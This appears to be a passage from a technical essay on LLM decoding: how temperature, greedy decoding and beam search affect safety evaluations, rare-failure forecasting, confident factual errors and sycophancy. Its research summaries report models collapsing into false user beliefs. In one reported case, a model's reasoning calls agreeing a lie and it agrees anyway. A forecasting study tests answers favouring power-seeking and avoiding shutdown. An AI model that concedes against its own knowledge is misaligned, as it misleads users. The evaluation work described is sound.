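Larsen recommends one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when an evaluator mixes temperatures. With mixed temperatures, one sample matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and ten samples matched it 97.8% of the time.

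These numbers are useful for finding out what a model usually does, but they don't show how many samples it takes to catch a rare failure. The reference label is only the majority label among the same small set of answers. If a model complies with a dangerous request 10% of the time, the majority label will nearly always be "refusal", and one sampled refusal will count as correct. Three samples would miss the failure 73% of the time.

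Broadwater suggests taking more samples per prompt, and finds that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50. Models that looked similar with three samples at T = 0 could differ substantially in these larger tests. Some of that difference may come from temperature, since the larger tests also included temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8, and Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure. Even 50 samples are too few to detect rare failures reliably. A failure with a 1% chance per sample would not appear in 61% of 50-sample tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p, an evaluator needs about 3/p samples, or 300 for a 1% failure rate and 3,000 for a 0.1% rate.

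### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

At T = 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text across all five of Larsen's seeds for only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for 17.6%, even though greedy decoding uses no random numbers and the seed should have made no difference.

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

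Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of the additions varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, partly determines how the software splits up the additions. An identical batch would produce identical output, but a user can't control what other people send. The more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for this kind of computation.

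Tiny numerical differences change the text only when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing a recipe after the words "sugar, flour, and". The model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

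Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always identical. At the next token, 992 answers started to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers diverged further at later tokens where the top candidates were nearly tied, and the most common complete answer appeared only 78 times.

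When the researchers replaced the software's arithmetic routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. A test job with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Changing the hardware can change a model's output even when the batch size is fixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that accuracy varied between them. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the variation. A larger batch doesn't necessarily cause a larger change. In a small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt in a batch of eight produced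 different text from token 58 onward than the same prompt alone, while batches of 32 and 128 made no difference.

For refusals, the position of the near-tie matters most. A rounding difference at token 103 of a biography changes a detail, but one at the first token of an answer to a harmful request could decide whether the model refuses. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small models with nearly identical copies whose weights were rounded to 8 bits, using greedy decoding for both. The judge labelled the two answers differently on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model, but the overall rate of harmful answers moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, within the margin of error.

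A single greedy answer would not be a good safety test even if it were perfectly repeatable. In the two-token example, greedy decoding returns "Sorry" whether "Sure" has a probability of 2% or 49%. Joshi and colleagues argue against making deterministic output the default goal because single deterministic runs underestimate the risk of rare, dangerous answers. But sampling can also be reproducible. An evaluator can use arithmetic that always rounds the same way and draw a thousand samples at T = 1 with recorded random seeds, so that someone else can reproduce all thousand.

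### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per request has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million requests. An evaluator would need about three million samples to be 95% sure of seeing it beforehand. Jones, Tong and colleagues instead try to predict such failures from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

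They use the probability pᵢ that a given query will produce the unwanted behavior, which they call its elicitation probability. If people send n queries and get one answer to each, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the k-sample formula with a separate failure rate for each query. A few queries with unusually high failure rates often account for much of the total, so the forecast depends on the highest failure rates among many more queries than the evaluator has tested.

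The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each test query. If the behavior is a specific piece of text, software can multiply the model's probabilities for its tokens, which gives even a one-in-a-billion chance without any sampling.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a high score is among the queries.
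3. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back to probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. In an invented example, the top 1% of queries have probabilities above 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in rarity, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. The top 0.01% of queries would then have probabilities above 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and the top 0.001% above about 1 in 60. A model that never failed in a test of 1,000 queries could therefore have a serious weakness among 100,000.

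When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this imprecise can still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk. Underestimates are the worse error for safety. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

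Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed text or keyword, but a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query. The highest probabilities still followed roughly straight lines in many cases, though with more noise.

They also applied the method to behavior that doesn't require a malicious user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under system prompts that assigned it various jobs and personalities. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points, on questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability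 above 50%, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

A line fitted to ten points can change considerably with a different set of test queries. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to deployments a thousand times larger than the test, so applying them to billions of requests means extrapolating well beyond that range.

Later work by Angell and colleagues measures the probabilities that go into such a forecast with importance sampling, which draws answers from a distribution where failures are common and then corrects for how rare each answer is under the original model. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

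Better measurement still does not solve the problem of untested wording. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries, but users may adapt their requests to what works. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, even without intent to get around refusals, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

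## Temperature, factual errors and agreement with the user

A lower temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable, but whether it makes them more accurate depends on which answer the model already favors. For example, if a model at temperature 1 gives one wrong answer to a factual question a probability of 0.6, the right answer 0.3 and another wrong answer 0.1, lowering the temperature makes the first wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely.

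| Decoding | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| T = 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| T = 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

In this example, greedy decoding is wrong every time, so a user who asks again gets the same mistake. Raising the temperature to 2 makes the right answer slightly more likely. But if ten wrong answers shared the remaining 10% of the probability, each would become more likely and the right answer would fall to 24%.

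If an answer has probability pᵢ at T = 1, its probability at temperature T is:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

As with "Sorry" and "Sure", lowering the temperature always increases the more likely answer's advantage. With only two candidates, it therefore helps exactly when the right answer is already the more likely one.

With more candidates, lowering the temperature can help a right answer even if it isn't the most likely one. Differentiating ln qᵢ with respect to 1/T gives ln pᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼ ln pⱼ, so a slightly lower temperature helps any answer whose log-probability is above the current average. Suppose that at T = 1 the right answer has a probability of 30%, the leading wrong answer has 35%, and 35 other wrong answers have 1% each. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the right answer to 42%, because the 1% answers lose nearly all their probability. Lowering T further reduces the right answer's probability,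 to 18% at T = 0.1 and 0% under greedy decoding.

A benchmark contains some questions where the model's most likely answer is right and others where it is wrong. Suppose the model assigns the right answer a probability of 60% on half the questions, and on the other half assigns 30% to the right answer and 60% to a wrong one. Switching from sampling at T = 1 to greedy decoding raises accuracy from 45% to 50%, but the model now fails every time on the questions where a wrong answer is most likely, up from 70% of the time.

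### Confident errors

Training affects how firmly a model favors its wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 trivia questions. Each pair was a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. The researchers counted confident errors, meaning wrong greedy answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 of these errors, and the instruction-trained versions made 560 to 2,061. Some counts differ between the paper's tables, but all show a large increase. On these questions, instruction training seems to act much like a lower temperature, concentrating probability on the leading answer whether or not it is right.

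The researchers then took 1,000 confident errors from two of the instruction-trained models and sampled ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Mistral-7B: same error | Mistral-7B: correct answer | Qwen3-8B: same error | Qwen3-8B: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
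| 1 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

These percentages are hard to reconcile with how the researchers chose the questions. If each token has a probability of at least 95%, a four-token answer has a probability of at least 0.95⁴, or 81%, so single samples at T = 1 should repeat it far more than 44% of the time. The 44% may be the share of errors that recurred consistently across the ten samples, since the paper describes it both ways. The top-p result is even harder to explain. One token usually holds more than 90% of the probability in these short answers, so setting top-p to 0.9 should have removed nearly all the variation, but at T = 0.7 it changed the results by less than a point. I trust the direction of the effects in this table more than the exact numbers.

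The test also included only questions that greedy decoding got wrong, so it didn't measure how often sampling makes errors on questions that greedy decoding gets right. The 11% to 12% at T = 1 is therefore not evidence that a higher temperature improves overall accuracy.

For many of these questions, no reasonable temperature would recover the right answer. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, the correct answer scored on average 9.8 logits below the wrong one. A gap that size makes the correct answer about 18,000 times less likely than the wrong one at T = 1, and still more than 130 times less likely at T = 2.

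### Randomness in longer texts

A longer text gives a model more chances to make errors. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text with ten facts, each 90% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the whole text is correct only 35% of the time. In practice, one early misreading can cause errors in everything that depends on it. Freeman and colleagues don't include a lower temperature among their remedies. They argue that it reduces variation between runs but can't correct what the model has learned wrongly, though they did not test this.

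An older idea was to limit randomness only where it does the most damage. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that greedy decoding made fewer factual errors than nucleus sampling but produced more repetitive text. They reasoned that a sentence can begin in many ways, while its later words have to fit what came before. Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore lowers top-p with each token t of a sentence and resets it at the next sentence:

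pₜ = max(ω, p · λ^(t−1))

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and a floor ω of 0.3, the cut-off is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onward. This falling cut-off balanced factual accuracy and variety better than a fixed top-p. But the nucleus always includes the most probable token, so the method can only prevent errors that come from sampling unlikely tokens.

Researchers later developed methods to change which token is most probable. One, DoLa, contrasts the logits of the final layer with those of an earlier layer to favor tokens whose scores rise late in the network. When Huang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it removed 8.3% of the confident errors while preserving 97.1% of the correct answers. The gain was small, but DoLa was the best of the five training-free methods they tried.

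Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) ran a small temperature test on longer text in *Grounded Optimization*. GPT-4.1-nano rewrote 25 synthetic résumés to suit job descriptions, and software counted errors such as adding a cloud service that the original didn't mention, or listing a technology under a job that ended before the technology was released.

| Temperature | Errors per résumé, no safeguards | Standard deviation | Errors per résumé, all safeguards |
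|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 3.84 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 2.89 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 2.91 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.63 | 0.24 |

The results are too noisy to show whether raising the temperature increased errors, reduced them or had no effect. The unprotected model averaged fewer errors at higher temperatures, but the standard deviations are larger than the averages, and the margin of error at T = 0 is ±1.50, about twice the difference between T = 0 and T = 1.

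With all the safeguards on, including instructions not to invent things and several automatic checks, errors doubled between T = 0 and T = 1. The increase came mainly from technologies too recent for the job, which rose from one case to four. Indukuri and Agrawal suggest that the model follows instructions less reliably at higher temperatures. They may be right, but if temperature made no difference, at least four of the five cases would still occur at T = 1 about 19% of the time.

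### What greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding also hides how uncertain the model is. In the first example, ten samples at T = 1 would usually include different answers if the leading wrong answer had a probability of 0.6, but would usually all give the same answer if that probability were 0.99.

Semantic entropy, a common error detector, uses this variation. The software samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates:

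SE = −Σₖ p(Cₖ) · ln p(Cₖ)

Here p(Cₖ) is the share of samples in group k. If six of ten samples give one answer, three give another and one gives a third, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten agree, it is zero. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong. A developer can still show users the greedy answer and use the extra samples only as a check.

This method can miss a mistake that the model repeats across samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested error detectors on four models and seven datasets, usually with ten answers per question at T = 1. The share of wrongly answered questions for which all samples fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases. Some of this agreement may be an artifact of the grouping, which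 used a numerical measure of similarity and could easily group answers that differed only in a date or an amount.

When the samples agree and so form a single group, token probabilities can help identify wrong answers. In these cases, an uncertainty score based mainly on token probabilities was typically higher for wrong answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, had lower uncertainty scores than the median correct answer.

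Huang and colleagues found that training can weaken the signal. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-trained ones. A related detector, which checks how often samples agree, scored 0.52 to 0.54 when tested only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. This test is harsh because it leaves out the uncertain answers that the detector catches best.

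The best temperature for detecting errors may differ from the best one for answering. Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature for detectors that combine semantic entropy with token probabilities. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the average AUROC rose from 0.634 at T = 0.5 to 0.706 at T = 1.2. The share of questions whose sampled answers were all grouped as having the same meaning fell from 89% to 79%, so the higher temperature apparently revealed uncertainty that the lower one had hidden. On AmbigQA, the AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.461 over the same range. One AmbigQA question is about how many people sit on a criminal jury, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Disagreement between samples is a poor sign of error on such questions. Each dataset had only about 200 questions, so the exact figures are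 uncertain.

### Agreement under pressure

Temperature can change how sycophantic a model looks even when the user's pressure has the same effect on its probabilities. Suppose a question has only one possible wrong answer, and a model gives the right answer a 90% probability when asked neutrally. When a user states the wrong answer as their opinion, that probability falls to 60% in one case and 40% in another.

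| Share of right answers | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 75% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Mild pressure | 55% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Strong pressure | 45% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Under greedy decoding, the model shows no sycophancy under mild pressure and total sycophancy under strong pressure. The effects of mild and strong pressure both look smaller at T = 2 than at T = 1, mainly because the model is less accurate on the neutral question. An experimenter who compares two models at different temperatures could easily rank them in the wrong order.

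*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied the temperature of DeepSeek V4 Pro in long arguments over 100 questions that rest on a false assumption. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who sincerely believed something false and pressed the point for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. It also judged whether DeepSeek had collapsed, which required DeepSeek to assert the false belief as a general truth in its own words. An apology or a vague concession didn't count.

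| Temperature | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Average turn of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 91% | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 93% | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 92% | 7.8 |
| 1 | 47% | 91% | 8.8 |

The average counts conversations without a collapse as 25 turns. The collapse rates also include questions where the model's first reply didn't state the correct position, which happened with 8 of the 100 questions at the default temperature of 0.6. Those cases show ignorance rather than sycophancy, but there are too few to explain the result.

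Collapse rates above 90% leave little room for an increase, but a large decrease would have been visible. If the chance of collapse is the same on every turn, a 92% rate over 25 turns means a chance of about 10% per turn. Halving that per-turn chance would have lowered the total to about 71%. Reducing it by a fifth would have lowered the total only to about 87%, which is hard to distinguish from random variation with 100 questions.

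Greedy decoding produces a concession only when each of its tokens is the most probable next token. If the settings worked as intended, the result at T = 0 therefore means that the user's pressure must usually have changed which tokens were most probable, and lowering the temperature can't fix that.

However, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned before it answered, and some providers ignore the temperature setting for reasoning models. If DeepSeek's service did so here, the four rows are repeats of one experiment and can't be used to measure the effect of temperature. Different wording between the runs wouldn't prove that the setting was applied, because ordinary sampling also produces it. A better check would be to send one fixed conversation many times at T = 0 and at T = 1 and compare how much the replies vary.

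Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler test in *Beacon*. They gave models a user's message with two ready-made replies, one well reasoned and one flattering, and asked which showed stronger reasoning. They tested the effect of temperature on three older models, using 75 items.

| Model | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B Instruct | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
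| Gemma 2 27B | 93.3% | 92.0% | 18.7% |

The percentages are the share of items on which the model chose the well-reasoned reply. From T = 0.5 to T = 1, the number of such items fell by one each for GPT-4o and Gemma and did not fall for Mixtral.

The fall at T = 2 mostly reflects broken output. The model had to reply with the letter A or B, and anything else counted as a failure. A model that picked letters at random would score about 50%, so loss of judgment alone can't explain Gemma's 18.7%. Pandey and colleagues also attribute the drop to incoherent answers, although they put GPT-4o "well below 50%" in their text and at 81.3% in their table. They suggest that Mixtral held up because of its instruction training, but Gemma had such training too. A cut-off such as top-p, applied to only one of the two models, could also explain the difference.

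Beacon is weak evidence about how a model responds to users, because recognizing flattery is easier than avoiding it. The test's instructions also warned the model against excessive politeness and emotional validation. A model could pass at every temperature and still end up agreeing with a user who persists.

### Testing for lies

Accuracy scores and collapse rates don't show whether a false answer contradicts what the model represents as true, as a lie would. The closest evidence comes from the reasoning that Tang and colleagues collected. In 76 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 92 collapses, the correct fact still appeared in the model's reasoning on the turn when it gave way. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The model's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply agreed without the correction.

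This looks much more like dishonesty than an ordinary factual error does. But the researchers examined the reasoning only at the default temperature. Another temperature might change how often the model concedes against its own reasoning, even if the total number of collapses stays the same.

A direct test would compare a model's neutral answers with its answers when it has a reason to deceive, taking many samples of each at several temperatures. Even without a reason to deceive, a model that answers a two-option question correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 will contradict itself in 18% of pairs of answers. This rises to 37.5% at T = 2 and falls to about 2% at T = 0.5. An experimenter who compared one neutral answer with one answer under pressure could therefore mistake the added randomness at high temperature for lying.

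## Beam search and the most probable text

Temperature and the cut-off rules change the odds for one token at a time, so they can't take account of where a token leads. Beam search can, because it compares several longer pieces of text. Suppose a model answers "How was the film?" in two words, with these invented probabilities:

| First word | Second word | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
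| Quite (0.6) | good (0.3) | 0.18 |
| Quite (0.6) | long (0.25) | 0.15 |
| Quite (0.6) | funny (0.25) | 0.15 |
| Quite (0.6) | sad (0.2) | 0.12 |
| Not (0.4) | bad (0.9) | 0.36 |
| Not (0.4) | good (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding takes "Quite" and then "good", which gives an answer with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. It never checks what could follow "Not", so it misses "Not bad", which at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 is twice as probable. Beam search with a width of two finds it:

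1. The software keeps the two most probable first words, "Quite" and "Not".
2. It extends each with every possible next word and multiplies the probabilities, which gives the six answers in the table.
3. It keeps the two most probable, "Not bad" and "Quite good".
4. For longer texts it repeats steps 2 and 3, leaving finished texts as they are. When the most probable text on the list is a finished one, it returns that text.

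"Not bad" is the most probable single answer, but 60% of sampled answers would still begin with "Quite".

Beam search can miss the most probable text if the first few tokens of that text are too improbable for it to keep. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search that always finds it. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so the search can safely abandon any partial text that is already less probable than the best finished one. This is too slow for everyday use, but it shows which text the model assigns the highest probability.

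### Why the most probable text can be a bad answer

Stahlberg and Byrne tried three kinds of search with an English-to-German translation model on 2,169 sentences. The BLEU score measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
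| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Exact search produced by far the worst translations, because for more than half of the sentences the most probable output was an empty translation. Beam search worked well only because it failed to find these empty translations. Dividing each score by the length of the text stopped the translations from being too short, but exact search still did slightly worse than ordinary beam search.

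The most probable text can be empty. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) gave a translation model a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The model assigned "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" a probability of about 1 in 15,000, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. The empty translation got about 1 in 2,700. Sampling would produce the empty translation about once in 2,700 tries, while exact search would produce it every time.

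In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 passages and counted how many continuations ended in a loop. The share was 73.7% with greedy decoding, 28.9% with a beam of 16 and 0.4% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, compared with 0.3% for human text. Each time a phrase repeats, the model gives the next repetition a higher probability. The beam of 16 looped less than greedy decoding largely because its texts were shorter, and from a width of 64 the model tended to stop immediately.

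Human writing is much less predictable than beam search output. Holtzman and colleagues report figures that imply a typical token probability of about 8% for human text and 68% for beam search. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so a text made of the most expected words will be unlike anything a person would write.

These failures are a case of overoptimization, with the model's own probability as the proxy reward. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 people to rate GPT-2 texts that ranged widely in probability. The least probable texts were gibberish. Ratings improved as probability rose, up to a point, and then fell as the texts became repetitive. Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples were past that point, so ordinary sampling rarely runs into the problem, but a thorough search for the most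 probable text usually will.

A better model wouldn't necessarily fix this. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good wordings, and training data in which one of ten bad texts sometimes replaces a good one. If such a replacement happened even once in a trillion examples, a perfectly trained model would still give a bad text the highest probability, because the probability of a good abstract is split among so many wordings.

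They also ran exact searches on Alpaca and Guanaco, two 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. The most probable response was empty for 16% of prompts with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, mostly when the prompt was open-ended. Alpaca typically gave an empty response a probability of about 1 in 55,000.

Searching for probable text does help when errors are varied. If a model misspells each word with a probability of 10%, the most probable 100-word story has no misspellings, while a sampled one has about ten on average and avoids them all only about once in 38,000 tries.

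### One stock refusal against a thousand answers

The same reasoning has a consequence for refusals. What follows is a derivation from invented numbers, not an experimental result.

The most probable text can be a refusal even when a model is much more likely to answer. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of giving a stock refusal, always in the same words, and an 80% chance of answering. The answers are spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, so each has a probability of 0.08%, and rarer texts make up the other 5%. Ordinary sampling gives an answer about 80% of the time. Exact search for the most probable text always returns the refusal, which is almost 190 times as probable as any one wording of the answer.

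Even a narrow beam can have this effect. Suppose every answer begins with "Sure", followed by three tokens with ten equally likely options each, while the refusal begins with "Sorry" and always continues the same way.

| Tokens so far | Stock refusal | Most probable partial answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 80% |
| 2 | 15% | 8% |
| 3 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 15% | 0.08% |

Greedy decoding picks "Sure", and the model answers. Beam search with a width of two also keeps "Sorry", and the sequence that starts with it is more probable from the second token onward, so the model refuses. The two methods give opposite results even though neither uses randomness.

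However, beam search isn't always the more cautious method. Suppose a model answers a harmful yes-or-no question with a plain "Yes" 10% of the time and otherwise gives one of 1,000 equally likely refusals. Exact search returns "Yes", because each refusal has a probability of only 0.09%. Whether the search returns a refusal or an answer depends on how much the wording of each varies for that prompt.

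For the same reason, beam search could make a model look more sycophantic. If a user objects to a correct answer, the model might give a stock apology, because it has one standard way to apologize and many ways to defend its answer.

Early chat models had a similar problem. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, a 2015 paper on generic replies, reports that variants of "I don't know" ranked highest in a search for the most probable reply, although only 0.45% of the training sentences contained that phrase.

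### What experiments have measured

Few experiments compare refusals under beam search and sampling. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 0.7 on six models and found little difference in refusals, but it didn't test a wider beam.

The closest test is *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a method that steers a model with the probabilities of a second, safety-trained model while searching over several continuations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the system still refused roughly 25% to 52% of the time when the second model had no safety training. The paper attributes these refusals to the beam search alone. But by default a language model judges the continuations, so the result is better evidence about selection by a judge than about the most probable text.

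In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that 47.8% of the facts in texts by Llama-2-7B-Chat were correct with beam search, compared with 44.7% with greedy decoding and 44.8% with nucleus sampling. They suggest that randomness causes some of the errors, but that can't explain why greedy decoding, which isn't random, did no better than nucleus sampling. Beam search's advantage may come from comparing whole phrases, or partly from tuning, since they reported each method at its best settings for the dataset.

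Summaries show a similar pattern. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), beam search stayed closest to the source document on nearly every measure, and nucleus sampling did worse than greedy decoding. The source document limits what a good summary can contain, so good summaries of it differ less in substance than good stories do.

Training also narrows the gap between decoding methods. Shi and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 spread its probability over far fewer tokens than the base version and repeated itself much less, even under greedy decoding. GPT-2's failures are therefore a poor guide to how often beam search would ruin a modern chat model's answer.

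### Searching with a score for each reasoning step

Beam search can also use a score other than the model's own probability. For mathematics, developers often use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Final-answer verifiers, by contrast, judge only the finished solution. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained one to estimate the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer. With a budget of 16 and four continuations per step, their search works as follows:

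1. The language model samples 16 possible first steps, each a piece of reasoning rather than a single token.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best four.
3. The language model samples four possible next steps for each, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. The software repeats this until the solutions are complete, up to a limit of 40 rounds. It then adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

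Using a PaLM 2 model and 500 competition problems, Snell and colleagues compared this with drawing complete solutions and choosing among them at the end. Beam search did much better with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse with large budgets.

The effect depended on a problem's difficulty, measured by how often the language model solved it unaided. On the easiest two of five levels, beam search got worse as the budget rose from 4 to 256. On the third and fourth levels, it consistently beat choosing among complete solutions. On the hardest level, no method helped much.

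On an easy problem, most candidates are already right, so a search can improve little, but it can still favor candidates with features that the scorer wrongly rewards. Some of the heavily searched solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. These resemble the loops and empty translations that come from maximizing probability, although the scorer here was a separate model. Lookahead search, the most powerful method, generated a few further steps before scoring each candidate, and it generally did worst for the same amount of computing.

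The scorer also has to suit the model. Snell and colleagues first trained a scorer on data based on GPT-4's solutions, but found it easy to exploit with PaLM 2. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also concludes that the best search method depends on the reward model. With a suitable reward model, the gains can be large. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), step-scored search brought a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to about the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter one on three mathematics datasets.

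Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, directly tested how much the scorer matters. They ran the same step-by-step search with two scorers, the language model's own probability for the text and a process reward model, on 5,975 questions from ten subjects.

| Model | Own probability: no search → width 4 | Process reward model: no search → width 4 |
|---|---|---|
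| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

They explain the difference by random errors in the scores. If a right step is better than a wrong one by Δ, and the scores have random errors with standard deviation σ, the best-scoring of many wrong steps gets a lucky bonus that grows with their number. The bonus reaches Δ when the number of candidates is about:

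n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

A search of width k compares k² candidates at each step. If Δ equals σ, n̂ is 2.6 and no search is worthwhile by this rule. If Δ is twice σ, n̂ is 8.4, which allows a width of two. If Δ is three times σ, n̂ is 91, which allows a width of nine. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search.

But random errors alone can't explain why accuracy would fall below its level without search. As long as right steps score higher on average, picking the top-scoring step is still better than picking one at random, even with far more than n̂ candidates. A real decline would suggest that the model assigns higher probability to bad steps, as it does to loops in stories. The declines for Llama and Mistral are less than twice their standard errors, so they may just be due to chance. The evidence that the process reward model helps is stronger, because all three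 models improved.

Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths only up to four, so their results don't conflict with the harm that Snell and colleagues saw at larger budgets. They recommend comparing a width of two with no search on a small set of questions before trying a wider beam. Close scores are another warning sign. In one biology test that scored candidates by the model's own probability, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections, so the choice between them was close to random.

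## How picking the best of n answers acts as optimization

The step-by-step search that Snell and colleagues tested uses its scorer throughout the solution. Best-of-n is simpler. The software samples n complete answers independently, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score.

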